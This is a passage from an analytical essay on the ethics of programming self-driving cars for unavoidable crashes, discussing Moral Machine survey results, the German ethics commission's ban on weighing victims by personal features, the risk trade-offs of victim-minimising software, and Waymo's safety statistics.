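Two years after the surveys of passengers, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan were part of a larger team that asked people online about these distinctions. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories for *The Moral Machine experiment*. Visitors to their website saw a drawing of two possible outcomes of an unavoidable accident involving a self-driving car and clicked on the one they preferred. In one scenario, a car with failed brakes could hit three elderly people who were crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside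 it.

A session consisted of 13 such accidents. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Several factors usually differed at once, so the team used a statistical method called conjoint analysis to estimate how much each one contributed to the choice. The probability that users spared young characters was 0.49 higher than the probability that they spared old ones, which means that users choosing between a young group and an old group spared the young about three times in four.

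Only the preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were stronger than the preference for the young. The preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries and stronger in a cluster of mostly Latin American ones. Almost half a million users also answered questions about themselves, and Awad and colleagues found that these users did not split into groups with opposite preferences by sex, age, income, education, politics or religion.

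The team compared its results with the commission's rules. Rule 7, which puts human life before animals, matched public expectations. They read rule 9 as leaving open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to spare many, and pointed to strong public support for doing so. That reading gives too little weight to the same rule's ban on offsetting victims. They also found that rule 9 "clearly clashes" with the public's preference for sparing the young. They did not conclude that governments must follow this preference, but warned that a government that refuses children special status will have to explain why and should expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

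### Adding an option to treat people equally

Users of the Moral Machine had no way to answer that age should be irrelevant. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this had produced some of the results. Their main study had 2,352 participants, 1,174 in the United States and 1,178 in Britain, from samples that roughly matched the population. About half had to choose between two groups, for example killing men to save women or the reverse. The others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

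When participants had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved women. Among those who could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did so. The shift was smaller for age, but still large. According to figures that Paulo and colleagues give from the study's supplement, 96.1% saved children over elderly people when they had to choose. When equal treatment was an option, 77.3% preferred it and 22.2% wanted to save the children.

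In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine team objected to the wording, pointing out that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not, which made the third more attractive. It could just as accurately have been described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately.

Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In their second study, with 843 Americans, the third option let the car decide whom to kill and whom to save without considering the feature in question. Support for ignoring sex was still 92.6%. For age it fell to 61.1%, and 38.8% now wanted to save the young. Lawbreaking was the exception among the personal features, as 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 993 participants chose which of two cars to allow on the road, and 89.9% preferred the one that considered only matters such as the number of victims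 to the one that also considered personal features.

The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data. After judging the 13 accidents, users could open a page with nine sliders and indicate how much each factor should matter, with the middle of the scale meaning equal treatment. More than 99% of those who saw the page moved at least one slider, a total of 585,531 users. The table compares their answers with the other results and takes the Moral Machine figures from Paulo and colleagues.

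| Choice | Moral Machine effect | Ignore the difference (Bigman and Gray, second study) | Most common slider answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More or fewer lives | 0.51 | 17.9% | Save more |
| Young or old | 0.49 | 61.1% | Save the young |
| Law-abiding or lawbreaking | 0.35 | Under half | Save the law-abiding |
| High or low social status | 0.35 | 84.7% | Equal |
| Fit or unfit | 0.16 | 88.8% | Equal |
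| Women or men | 0.12 | 92.6% | Equal |

The slider results are weaker evidence than they seem. Each slider started at a position the website had estimated from the user's earlier choices, and Paulo and colleagues suspect that people did not like to contradict themselves. Still, many users moved the age slider closer to the middle. Equal treatment is also ambiguous. It could mean that the car ignores age and stays in its lane, or that it chooses at random, and people who like the first idea may dislike the second. A random choice between a large group and a small one would kill the larger group about half the time.

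Even so, the two teams agree on more than their exchange suggests. When given the option of equal treatment, most people want cars to ignore sex, fitness and social status, as rule 9 requires. On age, the evidence conflicts, and answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Public opinion differs most clearly from the commission on whether cars should save the greater number. In Bigman and Gray's second study, 81.6% of participants wanted to save more lives even when they could choose equal treatment. Neither of Bigman and Gray's samples was German, and the Moral Machine's users had chosen to play an online game about car crashes.

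### Can a survey justify a norm?

Armin Grunwald, a specialist in technology assessment who had sat on the commission, thought the Moral Machine could not answer the question. In *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?* ("Which Ethics Should Autonomous Cars Follow?"), Science Media Center's collection of expert reactions for journalists, he argued that neither games nor surveys can establish which norms are ethically permissible. A poll after any terrible crime, he said, would almost certainly favour the death penalty. He accused the Moral Machine team of a beginner's mistake, the naturalistic fallacy of deriving what ought to be from what is.

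Silja Vöneky, a professor of international law in Freiburg, added a legal version of the objection in the same collection. Intuitions can reflect prejudice, for example about women's position in society, so we have to judge them by ethical principles and not the other way round. States that have ratified the human rights treaties could not turn a discriminatory preference into law, however many people shared it.

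Grunwald is right about justification, but Awad and colleagues had claimed less than he suggests. They wrote that public preferences should not necessarily be the main arbiter of policy, and that people will not tolerate cars whose rules they find repellent. The second claim is a prediction about acceptance, and surveys can be evidence for it. According to Paulo and colleagues, Bonnefon later explained that the team had included social status and fitness to make clear that nobody should blindly follow the results. He also thought it unfortunate that the German commission had not given citizens a chance to voice their preferences, especially where its own experts disagreed.

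Some of the team's language invited Grunwald's criticism. They said the three strongest preferences, including the one for sparing the young, might be "essential building blocks for machine ethics". Paulo and colleagues defend a role for public opinion in making law, but see a danger when a majority votes against an identifiable group. If 70% of a population were old and voted to spare the old, the result would be weak evidence of what is right. The same caution applies when a mostly young group of internet users votes to spare the young.

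The bioethics site BioEdge reported on an experiment whose participants also tended to favour younger people. The researchers noted the conflict with the German commission's norms and made the milder recommendation that policymakers discuss those norms openly with the public. This would meet the Moral Machine team's demand for an explanation without basing the norms on a survey.

### Is jaywalking a personal feature?

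Lawbreaking is the one trait in these surveys that both research teams found people willing to count, and it is unclear whether the Road Traffic Act's ban on weighting lives by personal characteristics covers it. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, describe a car that must hit either a jaywalker or someone who is obeying the law. They doubt that obedience to the law in a given situation is comparable to ethnicity, age or sex. (Lütge had been a member of the commission.)

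Rule 9's examples of personal features are age, sex and constitution. These support a narrow reading that excludes jaywalking, which is conduct a person can stop. Conduct also matters under the rule's protection of non-involved parties, because a pedestrian who steps out against a red light has arguably helped create the traffic risk.

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have already included conduct in their driving software, using variables for road users' responsibility, including their responsibility to obey traffic rules (TUM, 2023). The software assesses risks during ordinary manoeuvres such as overtaking a bicycle, so it need not be a program for choosing victims, but the same variables could determine the outcome in a dilemma situation.

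There are good reasons not to count illegal crossing against a pedestrian. The pedestrian may be a child who does not understand the signal, or someone who has stepped off the pavement to help an injured person, and the car will often be unable to tell. Awad and colleagues also found that users from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally, which they thought limited how far the commission's sentence on non-involved parties could serve as a model elsewhere.

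The constitutional position is uncertain too. Like the attackers in the Aviation Security Act judgment, a jaywalker is responsible for some of the danger. But he is not attacking anyone, and he may be unable to escape once the car can no longer stop. Even if a court treated jaywalking as conduct and not a personal feature, it would still have to decide whether a minor traffic offence can be a reason to kill the offender instead of someone else.

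## Whether software may be set to reduce the number of victims

The commission titled section 1.6 of the BMVI report "No selection of humans, no offsetting of victims, but principle of damage minimization". Most of the difficulty lies in reconciling the last principle with the first two. There the commission rejected sacrificing one person to save several, yet it defended software that aims for the lowest possible number of people injured or killed.

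The defence of programming cars to reduce the number of victims is an ex ante argument, which judges a rule by the risks people face before anyone knows whom a car will hit. Engineers who write crash software do not know who will be on the road when an accident happens. If their setting lowers the number of victims, it also lowers the chance that any particular road user will be one of them. Everyone then has a reason to want the setting, including a woman whom a car later kills because of it, since it had improved her odds. The commission concluded that such programming could be compatible with Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, provided that it reduces the risk to every single road user "in equal measure".

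The commission compared setting software to reduce the number of victims with compulsory vaccination. A vaccine harms a few of the people who receive it, but nobody knows in advance who, and everyone benefits from the lower risk of infection. The comparison works as long as the harm falls more or less at random. Doctors do not vaccinate a patient with a known severe allergy to the vaccine, however much that would protect others, and road users who could expect only harm from a crash setting would have a similar objection. The commission also did not mention that doctors vaccinate to protect the same patient the vaccine may harm, while a car would be set to swerve into a pedestrian to protect other people.

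Christoph Lütge, the business ethicist on the commission, described the outcome with fewer reservations in the TUM interview *Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies*. He said the number of victims had been "a topic of much debate", but the members had concluded that reducing it was justifiable. He did not mention the condition about equal measure. He also wanted the severity of injuries to count, so that a car would graze several people rather than kill one.

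When the interviewer brought up the hijacked aircraft, Lütge replied that its passengers can be identified, whereas nobody knows who a car's victims will be when the software is written. This argument is a little hasty, because parliament didn't know who would be aboard a hijacked plane when it passed the Aviation Security Act either. The cases still differ in that a minister would have had to make a new decision about particular passengers, while a car only carries out a decision made earlier.

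Julian Nida-Rümelin, who had spoken to the commission about dilemma situations, had already worked on the problem with Alexander Hevelke. Their joint paper, *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* (Hevelke 2016), discusses software that weighs potential victims against one another to minimise the number and severity of injuries. The subtitle calls this *Aufrechnen*, the word for what rule 9 forbids. Among the objections the paper considers are that the software might use its victims as mere instruments, raise the risk for certain groups, or create bad incentives. The commission's condition answers the objection about certain groups only if the condition can be met.

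### An invented example

Suppose that in each of 100 accidents a year, an automated car must hit either three people or one, and that everyone it hits dies. A car set to reduce the number of victims always hits the one person, while a car without that setting always stays on course and hits the three. The numbers are invented.

| Population | Deaths per year | Yearly risk per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
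| One million interchangeable road users | From 300 to 100 | From 30 to 10 for everyone |
| 100,000 who always travel alone | From 0 to 100 | From 0 to 100 |
| 900,000 who always travel in threes | From 300 to 0 | From about 33 to 0 |

The ex ante argument holds for the first population, because everyone's risk falls by two thirds and nobody could sensibly object in advance. The second and third rows together make up another population of a million, in which deaths also fall from 300 to 100. But the lone travellers were in no danger from these accidents before, and now they bear all of the danger. The setting was never in their interest, so the commission's condition is not met.

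Real road users are somewhere in between. Let *g* be a person's yearly chance of being in one of the threatened groups of three, and *a* her chance of being the lone person. Her risk of death is *g* without the setting and *a* with it, so she gains whenever *g* is larger than *a*. For every 100 people threatened alone, 300 are threatened in groups, so *g* is three times as large as *a* for the average person. Only people who are alone in traffic unusually often would lose, perhaps cyclists or widowed people who walk to the shops alone. If older people are alone in traffic more often than families, a car set to save the larger number will disadvantage them even though its software contains no variable for age.

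Taken literally, "in equal measure" is too strict a condition, since hardly any safety device helps everyone equally. Seat belts, for example, do nothing for pedestrians. A more workable condition would be that nobody's risk goes up, but this is not met either, because the risk to lone travellers does go up.

The ex ante argument is also hard to check. In the Science Media Center's *Ethik-Kommission zum automatisierten Fahren legt Richtlinien vor* (2017), a collection of expert reactions, the automotive engineer Hermann Winner remarked that one can judge only afterwards whether algorithms have disadvantaged a group of victims. The argument depends on knowing this before the cars are on the road. Simulations can provide an estimate, but it will be only as good as the assumptions about who walks where and with whom.

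### When several people are already in danger

Immediately after the ex ante argument, the commission restated its ban on sacrificing one person to save several. A lawyer can reconcile the two with the airbag comparison, since selling a product may be permissible even if a death it causes remains a wrong. That distinction helps a programmer less, because in the hypothetical accidents an instruction to minimise the number of victims is an instruction to hit the lone person, and the programmer must either include it or leave it out.

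The permission and the ban are compatible if the permission covers fewer cases than its wording suggests. The commission described a likely example of a case it covers, in which several lives are already under immediate threat and all that matters is saving as many innocent people as possible. It thought one could reasonably demand the action that leads to the fewest deaths in such a case. But it had "not yet been able to bring its discussions to a satisfactory end", had not reached consensus in every respect, and asked for in-depth studies. It did not set out the competing positions, but its footnote lists the utilitarian article by Dieter and Wolfgang Birnbacher alongside Hilgendorf's, which gives some idea of how far apart those positions may have been.

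The main difficulty is deciding who is already in danger. Suppose a car's brakes fail on a steep street and five people are on the crossing below, four on the left and one on the right, all within the width of the car's path. Steering to hit only the one seems right, and Hilgendorf would agree. But if that person stood further to the side, at the edge of the lane, at the kerb or on the pavement, he would at some point become a bystander whom the car may not hit, and a few centimetres should not decide that.

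The line is even less clear for automated cars. A trolley stays on its track unless someone touches the switch, but Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, including Lütge, point out in *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (2021) that a self-driving car has no such initial setting, because its software actively computes every path. Regulators could set a default. In *Enter Technico* (2025), a review of a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, Hölzer argues that cars in crash scenarios should brake rather than take evasive action. Under such a rule, the people already in danger would be those whom the car would hit while braking in its lane. Engineers can program this rule, but it will sometimes lead to avoidable deaths, and Geisslinger and colleagues note that straight-line braking is not always best when the obstacles are at different distances.

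### Spreading risk in ordinary traffic

Few cars will ever face a choice between three people and one, but every car distributes risk whenever it drives. Geisslinger and colleagues give the example of a car driving between a cyclist and a lorry. Moving towards the lorry shifts risk to the car's passengers, while moving away shifts it to the cyclist. A Google patent from 2014 described how a car might position itself in its lane to reduce its own exposure to risk. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) likewise treats following distances and yielding to pedestrians as ethical decisions with cumulative effects on safety and fairness.

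The 2021 framework measures each person's risk as expected harm, as a utilitarian program would, with harm on a scale from 0 to 1. For each path the car could take, it calculates three costs:

- **Total risk:** the sum of everyone's risks. The framework calls this the Bayesian principle, and it is the utilitarian component. It ignores who bears the risk.
- **Equality:** the sum of the differences between people's risks. Used alone, it would prefer the certain death of two people to a 1% chance of a scratch for one of them, because the two deaths are equal.
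- **The worst-off person:** the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. Used alone, it would accept a harm of 0.99 for a whole crowd, with certainty, to avoid a 1% chance of a harm of 1 for one person.

The software multiplies each cost by a weight, adds up the results and takes the path with the lowest total. Geisslinger and colleagues applied this to the standard trolley case, with five people on one path and one on the other. The total risk is 5 on the first path and 1 on the second. The other two principles score both paths the same, since the differences between the six people add up to 5 either way and the worst harm is always 1. So if total risk has any weight above zero, the car takes the second path and kills one person.

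They then changed the case so that each of the five would suffer a harm of only 0.2. The total risk is then 1 on both sides, and the other two principles favour hitting the five. That matches Lütge's view about grazing several people.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned the framework into working software. They estimated harm from American crash data, using the masses and speeds of those involved, the angle and area of impact, and whether a person is inside a vehicle. They also set a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it, the car stays behind. If every available path exceeds it, the car ignores comfort and speed and takes the path with the lowest risk score.

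The team ran the ethical planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and compared it with a selfish planner that protected only its own car and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner left its own car about as safe as the selfish one did and put much less risk on pedestrians and cyclists, though they still bore the most. However, the harm that simulated accidents caused to road users outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which the team attributed to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of accidents. The other vehicles in the simulation did not react to the car. The team gave all the principles equal weights in the simulation and left the final weights to a future social consensus.

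Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, examine whose view of the risk a car should take into account. They observe that a car cutting in from another driver's blind spot may be quite safe by its own calculations while the other driver has good reason to be alarmed. They simulated 683 scenarios with a car that considered only its own view of the risk, only the views of others, or both. Compared with the car that considered only its own view, the one that considered both accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk for itself and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The car that considered only the views of others did worst overall, because it put so much risk on itself. These percentages depend on the researchers' assumptions, since they had to set by hand how uncertain other road users were about the car's next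 move.

These results are good news for road safety, but they do not meet the commission's condition as it stands, because the passengers' risk goes up. One can answer that passengers are also pedestrians at other times, or that they would still be safer than with a human driver. The second answer changes the baseline, since the commission was asking how the programming itself affects each person's risk. Passengers may not mind the added risk much. In a survey by Krügel about risk in ordinary traffic, participants were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. This suggests that people may be less reluctant to buy self-sacrificing cars when the sacrifice is only a slightly higher risk.

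### Does such a planner comply with rule 9?

The 2022 planner complies with the commission's rule against distinguishing people by personal features. It uses no information about age or sex, and rule 5 practically requires its distinction between people with and without a vehicle around them.

The ban on offsetting victims is a problem for the principle of total risk, which Geisslinger and colleagues describe as allowing one person's risk to be "outweighed by the benefit done to another". They defend the principle with the commission's ex ante argument, which relies on programming the software before the potential victims are known. But only the weights are fixed in advance. The car calculates the total risk on the road, with particular people in front of its sensors.

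Offsetting one person's risk against another's is harmless at low probabilities. A driver who moves over a little for a cyclist, and so a little closer to a lorry, is not sacrificing anyone. As a collision becomes certain, however, the same sum becomes the trolley calculation. The formula keeps offsetting risks even after the car has passed the maximum acceptable risk. A manufacturer could use that maximum to switch to a different rule, such as braking in lane. Without such a switch, the planner complies with rule 9 in everyday traffic but breaks it whenever it would steer into a bystander, unless one reads the sentence on general programming as an exception to the ban.

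Other critics doubt that the principles should be mixed at all. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) responded to the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, published in the same journal as the planner. Tolksdorf and colleagues report the objection that some of the planner's principles had been taken out of context and can directly oppose each other. The conflict between principles is less damaging than it sounds, since the weights exist to settle it. But whoever sets the weights makes the moral decision, and numerical weights are hard to debate in parliament.

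### The positive balance of risks

Rule 2 allows automated driving only if it causes less harm than human driving. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains how an authority could estimate this. The authority would make a utilitarian calculation, adding up the expected harm in every traffic scenario, weighted by how often each occurs. In the invented example, software that minimises the number of victims would improve the balance in both populations, because deaths fall from 300 to 100 either way, but the total does not show what happens to the lone travellers.

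The commission gave the test a more limited role than a utilitarian would. It made a positive balance necessary for a licence, but did not treat it as settling every further question. In section 1.2 it granted that "from a purely utilitarian point of view" the advantages of automated driving appear to outweigh the risks, and then asked how far people should surrender themselves to their machines. It later said that no ethical rule always puts safety before freedom, and that a general gain in safety could not by itself justify making automated driving compulsory. A utilitarian might also oppose compulsion, but would want to examine its disadvantages first.

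The test is also used outside Germany. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, trace the industry's use of it to the commission's report and complain that companies usually adopt it without the other restrictions. They think it is inadequate as the sole criterion, partly because a fair baseline for human drivers is hard to establish, and say it can miss, among other things, the transfer of risk from one group to another. Hölzer similarly argues that fewer crashes in total could hide a shift of danger from people in cars to people outside them.

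The best current figures show no such shift. In September, the American robotaxi company Waymo (2026) published results for about 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo counted 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93% less frequent, those involving cyclists 86% and those involving motorcyclists 82%. Rule 2 concerns only the total, but these cars would also pass a test for each of those groups.

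People in the robotaxis have still gained more than people in the cars around them, though both are better off. Crashes in which an airbag went off in the Waymo car itself fell by 95%, while those in which one went off in any vehicle fell by 82%. The difference suggests that crashes in which airbags went off only in other vehicles fell by a little more than half. If "in equal measure" were read literally, this unequal gain would be a defect, which is another reason not to read the phrase that way.

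These numbers don't show what a Waymo car would do if it had to hit either three people or one. Such cases are so rare that software could handle them either way without visibly changing the total. The published categories also separate pedestrians from cyclists, but not lone pedestrians from those in groups, so they could not show whether the software made everyone else safer by putting lone pedestrians at greater risk.
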